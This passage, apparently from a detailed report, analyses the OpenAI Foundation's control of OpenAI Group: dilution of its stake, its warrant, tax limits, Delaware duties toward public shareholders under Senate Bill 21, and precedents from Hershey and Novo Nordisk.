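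A request to let shareholders remove directors by a simple majority, or to lift the yearly limit on removals, would be harder to classify. The Foundation could say that the change would hurt Class N "disproportionately", because only the Foundation appoints the directors whom others would be removing. OpenAI Group could answer that the new rule would treat all shareholders alike. The Foundation has the better argument, because its power to appoint directors is worth less if others can quickly remove them. But nine directors sit on both boards, so the two sides might never dispute the point, and the attorneys general might be the first to object.

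The Foundation would lose far more by giving up its Class N stock, a decision the memorandum leaves to the Foundation's board. The Foundation is guaranteed the power to appoint and remove directors, and the right to approve the six kinds of decision, only while it holds that stock. The safety rule would stay in the certificate, but the Foundation would have only its ordinary votes to defend it. The committee's contract might continue, but if OpenAI Group ignored it, the Foundation could no longer replace the directors responsible and would have to sue.

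A listing would not force the Foundation to give up the stock, and the memorandum sets no minimum stake that the Foundation must hold to keep it. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public, so they would struggle to justify giving the stock away. They might more easily defend selling it at a very high price by arguing that the money would pay for more charitable work.

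The list of changes that require notice to California does not mention giving up Class N. Doing so would almost certainly count as a change of control, but the memorandum does not define that term. Delaware's position looks clearer because, according to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI promised the state's attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

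A hostile buyer might instead try to buy up the float, the shares that trade freely on the exchange. If OpenAI raised $20 billion at its latest valuation and existing shareholders had not yet sold, 60% of the float would be about 1% of the company. The threat would grow once existing shareholders could sell. If the Foundation held 20% and every other share traded freely, a buyer with 60% of the float would own 48% of OpenAI Group and would need well over half of the remaining public shares to reach two-thirds. Even then, the buyer could remove only a third of the board each year, could not name a replacement and could not force a merger. The buyer would do better to persuade the Foundation to give up Class N.

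This protection against takeovers may have been part of the appeal of giving the nonprofit special rights. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering these rights to fend off a takeover bid, at a time when Musk was trying to buy control. The rights would protect the directors just as well if the Foundation had stopped putting the mission first.

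## How share sales reduce the Foundation's stake

The Foundation's Class N stock lets it choose OpenAI Group's directors no matter how few ordinary shares it owns. But those ordinary shares make up most of its wealth and count in the two-thirds vote that can remove a director. OpenAI has sold so much new stock since the recapitalization that the Foundation now probably owns about 22% of the company, down from 26%. An IPO could reduce that to about 20%.

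### Percentage, value and votes

Dilution usually means a fall in the percentage of a company that a holder owns, but people also use the word for a loss of value or votes, and one can happen without the others. Suppose a charity owns 26 of a company's 100 shares. If the company sells 25 new shares to investors, the charity still has 26 shares, but now out of 125, so its stake falls from 26% to 20.8%.

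The charity's holding loses value if the company sells new shares for less than they are worth. If the investors pay $10 a share, the company has $250 more in cash and the charity's shares are still worth $260. If the business has grown and the investors pay $15, the charity's shares are worth $390. But if a business worth $1,000 sells the new shares at $5, it takes in $125, so each of the 125 shares is worth $9 and the charity's holding falls to $234.

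The Foundation's voting power depends on how many votes each new share carries. If the new shares carry no votes, the Foundation keeps 26% of the votes despite owning 20.8% of the company. If they carry ten votes each, it has about 7% of the votes.

In OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, the Foundation's percentage ownership fell, but the value of its stake rose by tens of billions of dollars. Its power to appoint directors stayed the same.

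### The March round and what could follow

In February OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of the March round, with $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank and the rest from Amazon.

The effect of a funding round on a holder who neither buys nor sells is:

new percentage = old percentage × (1 − new money ÷ post-money valuation)

The March investors got about 14.3% of the company. Every existing holder therefore kept 85.7% of its old percentage, and the Foundation's 26% became about 22.3%. After a round, the Foundation's stake is worth its old percentage times the pre-money valuation. For March, that is 26% of $730 billion, or about $190 billion.

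The table applies the same calculation to the autumn round and a possible IPO. The calculation for the autumn round is based on the assumptions that $1.25 trillion is the pre-money valuation and that OpenAI raises the full $20 billion.

| Step | Post-money valuation | New investors' share | Foundation's percentage | Value of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | $500 billion | – | 26% | $130 billion |
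| March 2026 round, $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% | 22.3% | $190 billion |
| Autumn 2026 round, if it reaches $20 billion | $1.27 trillion | 1.6% | 21.9% | $278 billion |
| IPO at the same share price, if new shares are 7% of the total | $1.37 trillion | 7% | 20.4% | $278 billion |

If $1.25 trillion turns out to include the new money, the autumn percentage is still 21.9%, but the stake is worth $274 billion.

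The 7% figure is only an illustration, though Anthropic's IPO was about that size if you count only existing shares. OpenAI would raise about $96 billion by selling that much at the autumn price. A $20 billion IPO would leave the Foundation with about 21.6%.

The Foundation's wealth depends much more on the share price than on the number of new shares. If OpenAI listed at a pre-money valuation of $1 trillion, the Foundation's stake would be worth about $219 billion, $59 billion less than in the table. Its percentage would still be 20.4% if new shares were again 7% of the total.

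Funding rounds before OpenAI's recapitalization had already reduced Microsoft's percentage stake by about a sixth in the same way. Microsoft held roughly 27% after the recapitalization, but would have held 32.5% without those rounds, according to a joint statement quoted in Keegan's *OpenAI completes its restructuring, now controlled by a $130 billion nonprofit*.

### What the formula leaves out

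The formula covers only shares sold for cash. OpenAI also pays staff in stock, and since January 2026 it has used restricted stock units, according to The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). These are promises of shares that employees receive over time. OpenAI's stock pay of $2.6 billion in the third quarter was about 0.2% of the company at the autumn valuation. At that rate, stock pay would reduce the Foundation's stake by a little under 0.2 percentage points a year. This estimate is rough because accountants usually value stock pay at the price on the day of the grant. Shares that OpenAI issues to buy other companies also dilute the Foundation's stake.

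The Foundation's 26% already includes some of this dilution. Microsoft's 27% was on an "as-converted diluted basis", which includes promised shares and counts convertible stock as if it had already become ordinary shares. The Foundation's figure is probably on the same basis, since its 26%, Microsoft's 27% and everyone else's 47% add up to the whole company. Employees' old profit-sharing units had also become ordinary equity in the recapitalization. Only shares promised later should reduce the percentage further.

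Conversions at the IPO could still reduce the Foundation's stake if some investors have special terms. Late investors in private companies sometimes negotiate a right to extra shares if the IPO price is lower than what they paid, and OpenAI may have to list below its autumn valuation. OpenAI says all its equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock", which makes such terms less likely but doesn't rule out a separate contract that grants them.

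Money that investors have promised but not paid has a larger effect on the Foundation's percentage. If OpenAI issues the shares for Amazon's conditional $35 billion only when the money arrives, the March round has so far added at most $87 billion, and the Foundation held about 23.2% after it rather than 22.3%. In that case, the IPO would trigger Amazon's payment, and both the shares sold to the public and those issued to Amazon would dilute the Foundation. Amazon's shares would reduce its stake by nearly one percentage point.

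### Which percentage to rely on

Many 2026 reports still put the Foundation's stake at 26%. That figure was reasonable in January, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) used it. But in late March, Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) repeated both the 26% and the stake's $130 billion value, about a month after OpenAI had given a much higher value.

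OpenAI's February statement valued the Foundation's stake at "over $180 billion" but gave no percentage. The company's announcement at the end of the March round didn't mention the stake, and its page on its structure gives 26% only "as of the closing" of the recapitalization.

The February statement fits the calculation above. A stake worth $180 billion to $190 billion at the round's share price would be 21.1% to 22.3% of a company worth $852 billion. The lower end is possible if OpenAI had issued other shares since October.

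*Leaked Cap Table* (2026), an anonymous web page, lists the Foundation's stake as 25.8%, worth $220 billion, and Microsoft's as 26.79%. These round to the October figures of 26% and 27%, so the table seems to apply the old percentages to the new valuation. To keep 25.8% through the March round, the Foundation would have had to buy about $30 billion of new stock. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

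The New York Times reported on the Foundation's new tax filing, which values its equity at $140.2 billion on 31 December 2025. The Foundation's percentage stake can't be determined from this figure, because it predates the March round and relies on a valuation that OpenAI hasn't explained publicly.

The best estimate of the Foundation's stake at the end of 2026 is therefore about 22%, or about 23% if Amazon hasn't yet received the shares for its conditional $35 billion investment. The public S-1 should show the actual stake, because a prospectus must list holders of more than 5% of a company's voting shares.

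### The warrant

The Foundation may eventually recover some of its lost stake through its warrant. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The 15 years end in October 2040, so the warrant can't offset dilution from an IPO in 2027.

Tenfold growth over 15 years is about 17% a year. Assuming only funding rounds changed the share count, OpenAI's share price had already risen to about 2.1 times its October 2025 level by the autumn round. Reaching ten times the October 2025 level by 2040 would then require a further 4.7-fold increase, or a little under 12% a year.

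OpenAI's page on its structure shows that the trigger is a share price, though Taylor called it a "valuation milestone". A company can raise its total valuation by selling more shares without raising the price of each one. Without any new shares, a tenfold rise in the share price would have made OpenAI Group worth $5 trillion. With all the new shares in the table, it would have to be worth about $6.4 trillion for the price to reach the same level.

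The further the final share price is above the set price, the more equity the Foundation receives. A common kind of warrant, in which the holder takes its profit in shares instead of paying cash, would work this way. If such a warrant covered 100 shares at a set price of $10, a final price of $12.50 would give the holder a $250 profit, which it would receive as 20 shares. A final price of $20 would give it a $1,000 profit, or 50 shares.

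OpenAI hasn't published the set price, the number of shares the warrant covers or the payout formula. It also hasn't said what would happen if someone bought the company before 2040. In its tax filing, the Foundation reported rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares, separate from its $140.2 billion in equity. These rights are probably the warrant, but it's unclear whether the figure is the estimated value of the warrant today or of the shares it might bring.

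A listing would make the warrant easier to judge. As long as OpenAI is private, its share price comes from occasional negotiations or an appraiser, and the Foundation appoints the directors who would oversee the appraisal. On an exchange, anyone could look up the price. A single day's price could still be misleading, so it would matter whether the contract uses an average over several days. Investors would also want the terms in the prospectus, since a payout in 2040 would dilute their shares.

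### Why the Foundation might sell

The Foundation's stake would also shrink if it sold shares itself, and its spending commitments give it good reason to sell. In October 2025 it promised to spend $25 billion, initially on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). It had awarded only about $41 million in 2025. OpenAI Group is losing more than $10 billion a quarter, so the Foundation is unlikely to be able to fund this spending from dividends.

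Selling $25 billion of stock at the autumn price would cost the Foundation about two percentage points, taking it from 21.9% to 20%.

A listing would give the Foundation a much larger market to sell in, but SEC Rule 144 restricts resales by holders who control a company. In any three months, the Foundation could generally sell no more than 1% of the shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever was greater, unless it registered a larger sale. One percent of OpenAI Group would be worth nearly $14 billion at the IPO value in the table, so the rule would barely slow a sales programme lasting several years.

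The Foundation also takes a risk by holding nearly all its wealth in one stock. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations that campaigns over the restructuring, wants the Foundation to diversify in case the AI boom ends, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. If the shares lost half their value after an IPO, as many large listings have in their first year, the Foundation would lose about $139 billion, more than five times the value of its whole programme.

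OpenAI has presented the concentration as an advantage. Taylor argued in 2025 that the nonprofit would have more to give away as the company succeeded. So far he has been right, because the Foundation would have missed a large gain if it had sold at the October price. But it could sell a tenth of its shares, cover the $25 billion and keep most of any future gain, so his argument is a better reason to sell slowly than to never sell.

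### Tax rules that could force a sale

A private foundation is a charity typically funded by one source, such as a family or a company. Under American tax law, it and its insiders may together hold at most 20% of a company's voting stock, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of Internal Revenue Service guidance. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated party effectively controls the company, and a foundation may keep up to 2% in any case.

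Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so these limits on private foundations don't apply to it. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity, although some commentators suggested after the recapitalization that its status had changed. The New York Times also treats the Foundation as a public charity in its report on the latest tax filing.

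Doubts about the public charity status of OpenAI's nonprofit were understandable. Many public charities keep that status by showing broad support from donors, and the nonprofit received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024.

If the Foundation were reclassified today, its ordinary shares alone would put it about two percentage points over the 20% limit, and dilution from an IPO could bring it almost down to the limit. But Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. Because the Foundation chooses the whole board, it could be far over the limit even after selling most of its ordinary shares. It might have to give up the Class N stock that gives it control.

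The Foundation would also have to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, as most large foundations do. On a stake of $278 billion, that would be about $14 billion a year, compared with the $1 billion it pledged in March. It would probably have to sell about 1% of OpenAI Group every year to raise the money.

### A possible government stake

The US government might become another large shareholder. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the March valuation (Ziady, 2026, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*). Under the proposal, other leading AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends to the state government. Altman argued that this would let the public share in the gains from AI.

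He first raised the idea with the Trump administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). The July reports still described early talks. It was unclear whether the other companies would agree, and the plan might have needed an act of Congress. Accounts of the autumn funding round, such as Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), don't list the US government among the investors. This suggests the government hadn't acquired a stake by November, though OpenAI could have transferred shares to it outside a funding round.

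How much the Foundation would lose depends on what the government paid. In 2025, the government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 10% stake. If OpenAI Group instead gave the government new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total, the Foundation's stake would fall from 21.9% to 20.8%. It would also lose about $14 billion in value, because the company would have more shares but no new cash. If the 5% came entirely from the Foundation's holding, the Foundation would be left with about 17%.

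## Conflicts between the Foundation and public shareholders

The best estimate of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group is about 22 percent, so if the company gives up a dollar of profit for its mission, the Foundation loses about 22 cents and the other shareholders lose about 78. Each sale of new stock shifts slightly more of the loss onto the other shareholders. At present they are mostly employees, Microsoft and private investors who could negotiate before they bought. After a listing, many will be people who bought through a broker or whose pension fund bought for them.

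### What each side may want

The Foundation's directors have a legal duty to pursue the mission, even when that is expensive. Public shareholders can reasonably expect OpenAI Group to try to make money and to treat them fairly when it deals with the Foundation. The directors' duty and the shareholders' expectations are compatible most of the time, but they would conflict in some decisions.

| Decision | What the Foundation may want | What public shareholders may want | Purpose or money? |
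|---|---|---|---|
| Halting a model | To prevent serious harm, whatever the cost | Revenue from the model, or only a short delay | Purpose |
| Offering a product free or cheaply | Wide access to AI | Higher prices and earlier profits | Purpose |
| Refusing a merger | To keep control of the technology | The premium a buyer would pay for their shares | Purpose |
| Supplying the Foundation with staff and technology | Free help with its charitable work | Payment, or a limit on the cost | Money |
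| A Foundation share sale | Cash for grants, at the best price | A steady share price and no special terms | Money |

In a conflict over purpose, the Foundation loses money along with the other shareholders. If halting a model cuts OpenAI Group's value by 10%, the Foundation's shares also fall by 10%. But the Foundation can gain at their expense when the conflict is over money. Delaware judges leave most disputes over purpose to the directors, but they closely examine deals in which a controlling shareholder might enrich itself.

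The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI Group must follow, could produce the most extreme conflict over purpose. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by this promise. If OpenAI kept it, people who bought shares expecting OpenAI to build AGI first could find themselves owning part of a company that was helping a rival do so.

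The structure already creates a conflict over services. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group may not charge the Foundation for the staff and technology it supplies, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what the Foundation reasonably needs. So far there is more reason to worry about the charity than about public shareholders, who might object to an open-ended expense. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also noted that the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute corporate money. If the Foundation pays for things OpenAI Group would otherwise have bought, it is subsidizing the shareholders.

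Selling shares could also put the Foundation in conflict with public shareholders, because its Safety and Security Committee reviews models before the public knows about them. If the Foundation sold OpenAI stock shortly before the committee halted a release, the buyers would lose money because they lacked the committee's information. Federal law generally forbids insider trading, so the Foundation would probably have to schedule its sales in advance.

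### When Delaware judges step in

Delaware imposes special duties on a controlling stockholder. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), a holder qualifies by having:

- a majority of the votes for directors;
- a right, by contract or otherwise, to choose most of the board; or
- at least a third of the votes, together with managerial power that makes its position equivalent to majority control.

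The Foundation qualifies as a controlling stockholder because it chooses the whole board. Its ordinary shares alone would not be enough, since 22% is below the one-third minimum. So the Class N stock that secures the Foundation's control also gives public shareholders their best legal argument against it. Lawyers disagree about whether older case law still covers controllers who fall outside the new definition, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) argues against the view that it does. That dispute hardly matters here, because the Foundation clearly meets the new definition.

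Delaware judges review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that directors with no personal stake in a decision made it in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest, and they do not ask whether it was wise. A shareholder who cannot rebut the presumption will usually lose, however much money the decision cost.

Courts traditionally applied entire fairness review to deals between a company and its controlling stockholder. Redburn, Ginsburg and Friedmann (2026) call this review "an exacting inquiry" in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions*. The judge examines who proposed the deal and when, who negotiated for the company, what the directors knew, and what price an independent buyer or seller would have accepted. The defendants normally have to prove that the deal was fair.

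A company buyback of the Foundation's shares shows why judges are suspicious. If OpenAI Group pays the Foundation $12 billion for stock worth $10 billion, the company loses $2 billion. The Foundation still owns about a fifth of the company, so it bears about $0.4 billion of that loss and comes out about $1.6 billion ahead, at the other shareholders' expense.

### Senate Bill 21

Until 2025, a controlling stockholder that wanted to escape entire fairness review generally needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Delaware's legislature relaxed this in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which created "safe harbours", conditions under which a deal is protected from lawsuits over breach of duty. A shareholder can no longer win damages or a court order on those grounds if any one of these is true:

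- a committee of at least two disinterested directors, with power to reject the deal, approved it in good faith and without gross negligence;
- the deal depended on a vote of the disinterested shareholders, and a majority of the votes they cast were in favour;
- the deal was fair to the company and its shareholders.

If the controlling stockholder takes the company private, it needs both the committee's approval and a favorable stockholder vote, unless it can show that the deal was fair.

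*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*, by Neff, Gerber and colleagues, reports that legislators passed the new law in response to controversial decisions by the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, and that opponents called the law unconstitutional. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that challenge on 27 February 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, the Supreme Court saw the safe harbours as a legitimate use of the legislature's power that left the Court of Chancery's authority intact.

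OpenAI Group might struggle to form the required committee because its directors also sit on the Foundation's board, so they would owe duties to both sides in any deal between the two. A listing could make forming the committee easier. Under Senate Bill 21, directors of a listed company are presumed disinterested if the board finds that they meet the stock exchange's independence rules with respect to both the company and its controlling stockholder. Those rules mostly concern jobs, payments and family ties, and a board seat alone does not normally violate them. A shareholder would need "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut the presumption. The obvious fact to cite is the directors' duty to the Foundation, but it's uncertain whether a judge would find it sufficient.

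OpenAI Group could avoid the question by adding two directors who have no role at the Foundation. The Foundation would still choose them, but under Senate Bill 21 that alone is not evidence of bias. Or the company could put the deal to a vote of the other shareholders, which would give them a veto and more power than they have over almost anything else at OpenAI Group.

Public shareholders would find it harder to challenge the free services agreement than a new deal, because the agreement will already exist when they buy their shares. But it covers only what the Foundation reasonably needs. If the Foundation's board demanded a tenth of OpenAI Group's computing power, shareholders could argue that it had gone beyond the agreement and used its control to take more than the Foundation was entitled to.

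### The duty to balance

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may consider workers, customers or the public only as a means of increasing long-term value for stockholders. Section 365 of Delaware's corporate statute removes that limit for a PBC by requiring directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. So OpenAI Group can offer a free product because access to it is good for people, without having to show that it will eventually make money. But pricing is not usually a safety question, so the directors must still give stockholders' financial interests some weight.

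The Court of Chancery first applied this duty to a change of control in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. According to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), MPower Financing, a student-loan company and PBC, was running short of cash. A special committee of its board approved a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, saying the committee should have got them a better deal.

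Under the 1986 *Revlon* ruling, directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty, because a rule based only on price would contradict their duty to balance competing interests. It then dismissed the case because section 365 protects informed and disinterested decisions. If two buyers bid for OpenAI Group, its directors could accept the lower offer from the buyer they trusted more with the technology.

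The ruling would help the Foundation less than it appears to, because the MPower stockholders conceded that the committee was disinterested and did not challenge how it balanced the different interests. OpenAI's public shareholders would probably contest both. The court also left open whether judges might apply a tougher test in such cases and ask whether the directors' balancing was reasonable. Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs have listed or plan to, but case law on their directors' duties is still scarce, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

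Directors have another protection against paying damages themselves, which also applies only if they have no conflict of interest. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC director's failure to balance interests properly is not by itself disloyal or in bad faith, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

### Whether a safety halt is self-interested

Under Senate Bill 21, controlling stockholder transactions include deals between the company and its controlling stockholder, and acts that give that stockholder "a financial or other benefit" that stockholders generally do not share. A halt is not a deal with the Foundation and brings it no money. The Foundation would lose more money from a halt than almost any other holder.

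A public shareholder would therefore have to rely on the words "or other benefit". The shareholder would argue that the Foundation exists to pursue the mission, so a halt benefits the Foundation at other people's expense. This argument seems weak because OpenAI Group has the same mission, and if the halt works, everyone benefits, including the shareholder who is suing. A director's sincere belief that a model is dangerous is also a poor example of an interest that impairs judgment.

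An individual director could still have a real conflict of interest. A director who ran or partly owned a competing business might profit from a delay at OpenAI. The Foundation itself would have a conflict if it used a halt to push down the share price before exercising a right to buy stock. In such a case, a judge would not have to accept the claim that the decision was made for safety.

Nine people sit on both boards and have different duties on each. They must put the mission first at the Foundation, but at OpenAI Group they must normally weigh it against stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI Group's safety clause removes most of this difference by requiring directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A director who votes for a halt on safety grounds is therefore following the same instruction on both boards. The difference remains for decisions about prices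 and mergers, unless they raise a safety or security issue.

Shareholders might challenge the clause itself. Section 365 requires a PBC's board to balance the three interests in managing the company, and the Delaware Code gives the PBC rules priority where they differ from the rest of the corporate statute. A clause that tells directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests may therefore conflict with Section 365. OpenAI could reply that it balances the interests across its business as a whole, and that shareholders agreed to a different rule for one kind of decision.

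Winning that argument would probably not help a shareholder overturn a halt. The directors would have to consider the money, but they could still decide that the danger mattered more, and section 365 would protect that decision if it was informed and disinterested. The clause matters more when directors want to release a model, because it prevents them from citing the revenue as a reason to accept some risk. Senate Bill 21 still lets a stockholder, including the Foundation, ask a court to stop an act that violates the certificate.

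### When the Foundation uses its power directly

If OpenAI Group's directors refused to halt a model, the Foundation might replace them. The closest Delaware precedent is *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, which the Court of Chancery decided in 2024. A special committee of the retailer's board planned to liquidate part of the business. The controlling stockholder blocked the plan by changing the bylaws and removing two committee members from the board, and minority stockholders sued him.

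The court held that a controlling stockholder who uses its votes to change the status quo must not harm the company or the minority intentionally or through gross negligence. This duty is much lighter than a director's. According to Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* (2024), the stockholder need not actively promote the company's interests. The court looked closely at the removals and found no breach.

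On this reasoning, the Foundation could replace directors over a safety dispute if it had studied the danger and believed a halt was necessary. Shareholders might object that it was knowingly reducing the company's profits, but profit is only part of a PBC's purpose. Carelessness alone would not make the Foundation liable for damages, because under Senate Bill 21 a controlling stockholder owes them only for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law or an improper personal benefit.

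The Foundation would take little legal risk by refusing a merger. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Court of Chancery Holds Controlling Stockholders May Owe Fiduciary Duties* (2024) explains that a controlling stockholder may decline to sell its shares or vote against a deal. Public shareholders could therefore lose a large premium and have no claim against the Foundation.

### Two charities with listed companies

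The Milton Hershey School Trust, a charity that funds a school for poor children in Pennsylvania, has owned part of the chocolate maker Hershey for over a century. In 2002 it held about 31% of the company's capital but roughly 77% of the votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Hershey stock made up more than half of the trust's assets, and that July the trustees announced that they would sell their controlling interest to diversify.

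Other shareholders welcomed the planned sale, and the share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30, according to *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008). But Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might harm the town of Hershey. He asked a local court to make the trustees show why a sale should not require the court's approval, according to Komoroski's *The Hershey Trust's quest to diversify*. He argued that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", as quoted by a critic in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*. He obtained a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale, and the shares fell to $65.

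Shareholders who had held their shares throughout were 4% better off than before the announcement, but they had lost a premium of about a quarter. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. They put the cost to the charity at roughly $850 million, according to Harvard Law School's *When Sweet Charity Became Bittersweet*. These estimates are based on share price movements, so they reflect what a buyer might have paid but exclude any losses to the town. Still, the trustees and the other shareholders both wanted the sale, and the state blocked it. If the Foundation tried to sell its Class N stock, the attorneys general of California and Delaware might similarly intervene.

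In 2016 the snack maker Mondelez offered about $23 billion for Hershey. The trust then held about a third of Hershey's capital and about 80% of the votes, so no deal could go through without its agreement, even if other shareholders liked the price. Hershey's board rejected the offer, and Mondelez gave up two months later. Hershey's shares, which had jumped on news of the approach, then fell by about a tenth.

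The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control much more forcefully. It holds about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. By October 2025 the shares had lost more than half their value since the previous year, as the company fell behind its American rival Eli Lilly. The board wanted to add new skills and keep most of its members, but the foundation wanted a much bigger change. The chair and six other independent directors left. In November the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chair of the company.

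The other shareholders owned 72% of Novo Nordisk but could not have kept any director on the board. They kept their shares, and nobody offered to buy them out. The case shows that a charity with a minority of the capital can replace most of a listed company's leadership in a few weeks. It is no guide to what a Delaware judge would do, because Danish law governs the company. The foundation was also trying to improve the business, an aim most investors shared.

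### Could public investors force the Foundation to yield?

The case that they could has four premises:

1. Public shareholders will want more profit than the mission allows.
2. They will have legal ways to get it.
3. If those fail, they will sell their shares, and the falling price will hurt OpenAI.
4. The Foundation will give in to stop the damage.

Public shareholders will conflict with the Foundation in some cases, but a listing does not create that conflict. Many will want more profit, as OpenAI's private investors already do. Some will also support a halt, because a disaster could cost them far more than a delay.

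The claim about legal power is the weakest part of the argument. Public shareholders cannot choose directors and would find it very hard to remove one, and the courts would probably defer to the board's informed decision to call a halt. Shareholders have a better chance of stopping an unfair deal between OpenAI Group and the Foundation, but winning that case would protect their money without giving them any say over the mission.

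The share price is a more serious threat. A 10% fall from the autumn valuation would cut the value of the Foundation's stake by about $28 billion, more than its entire spending pledge. OpenAI would also have to sell about 11% more shares to raise the same amount. Hershey and Novo Nordisk were profitable when their charities resisted or overruled other shareholders, so neither urgently needed to sell new stock. OpenAI depends on new money, and investors' ability to withhold it may influence the Foundation's directors more than any vote.

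The Foundation's directors would then have to decide whether to give in. The law lets them accept a lower share price for the sake of the mission, and their duty to the charity may require it. Hershey's trustees gave in, but to an attorney general and a town, against the wishes of their fellow shareholders. At OpenAI, the same nine people would have to raise money for the company and protect the mission. Investors therefore could not compel the Foundation to give in, but they could still make it very costly to resist.

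### Buying with notice

Defenders of the structure can also reply that public shareholders will know what they are buying. The Delaware Code requires a PBC to identify itself as one conspicuously on its stock certificates and in every notice of a shareholder meeting. The prospectus would have to describe the Foundation's rights. Investors could then decline to buy the shares or pay less for them.

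Suppose investors would pay $100 for a share in OpenAI Group if the Foundation had no control, but expect decisions made for the mission to cost them $10 a share over time. They should then pay $90. If a halt later costs them $10 a share, the lower price has already compensated them. Those who owned the company before the listing, including the Foundation, bore the cost because they sold part of it for less.

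Hershey's shares were about 20% cheaper before the 2002 announcement than after it, which gives a rough idea of how large such a discount can be. Some of that gap was the premium that buyers pay for control of any company, so the discount for the trust's control was probably smaller. Shareholders who bought before the announcement paid the lower price, which makes their loss of the premium easier to defend.

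The reply works for halts, because buyers can foresee them. It does not excuse self-dealing, because a warning in a prospectus does not cancel the duty of loyalty. It is also weaker while the most important terms are secret. Investors cannot price the Safety and Security Committee's powers without seeing its contract, or the free services without knowing their limits. And a buyer who believed OpenAI's claim that its mission and commercial success advance together might see no reason for a discount.

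A high IPO price could be a bad sign for the mission. Investors might think safety will make OpenAI more valuable, but they might instead expect the Foundation not to use its powers. In that case, the first serious halt will surprise them, and the shares could fall sharply. The Foundation could reduce that risk by publishing the committee's contract before the sale and explaining the delays the committee has already requested.

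## Stock exchange and index rules for companies controlled through special shares

The discount that investors demand for the Foundation's control will depend partly on whether they can refuse to buy the shares. Index funds generally cannot, because they hold every stock on a published list in set proportions. Under current rules, OpenAI Group could list in New York with its Class N stock intact, and many index funds would have to buy its shares within weeks. Funds that track the S&P 500, the most widely followed American index, would have to wait at least a year.

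### Unequal votes on the two main exchanges

American companies have sold shares with unequal votes since at least 1898, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Dual Class Stock*. The practice became controversial in the 1920s, when a share issue by the carmaker Dodge Brothers caused a public outcry. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and Nasdaq both allow it today. The main restriction, in section 313 of the NYSE rulebook, is that the voting rights of existing public shareholders "cannot be disparately reduced or restricted". Nasdaq's policy is almost identical, because both exchanges modelled theirs on an SEC rule that a federal court struck down in 1990. The exchanges proposed a common replacement, which the SEC published in the Federal Register in 1994.

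The restriction protects people who already own traded shares. A class of stock created before an IPO takes nothing away from public shareholders, since they bought knowing that it existed. *Importance of Inferior Voting Rights* (Solomon, 2020) describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, went public on the NYSE in 2017 by selling shares with no votes. OpenAI's public shareholders would have no say in choosing directors, but that would not prevent a listing.

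After an IPO, a company generally cannot create a new class of shares with ten votes each or persuade public shareholders to swap their shares for ones with fewer votes. But the NYSE makes exceptions. It once approved an exchange offer involving shares with one vote and shares with a tenth of a vote, while acknowledging that the offer appeared to conflict with section 313.

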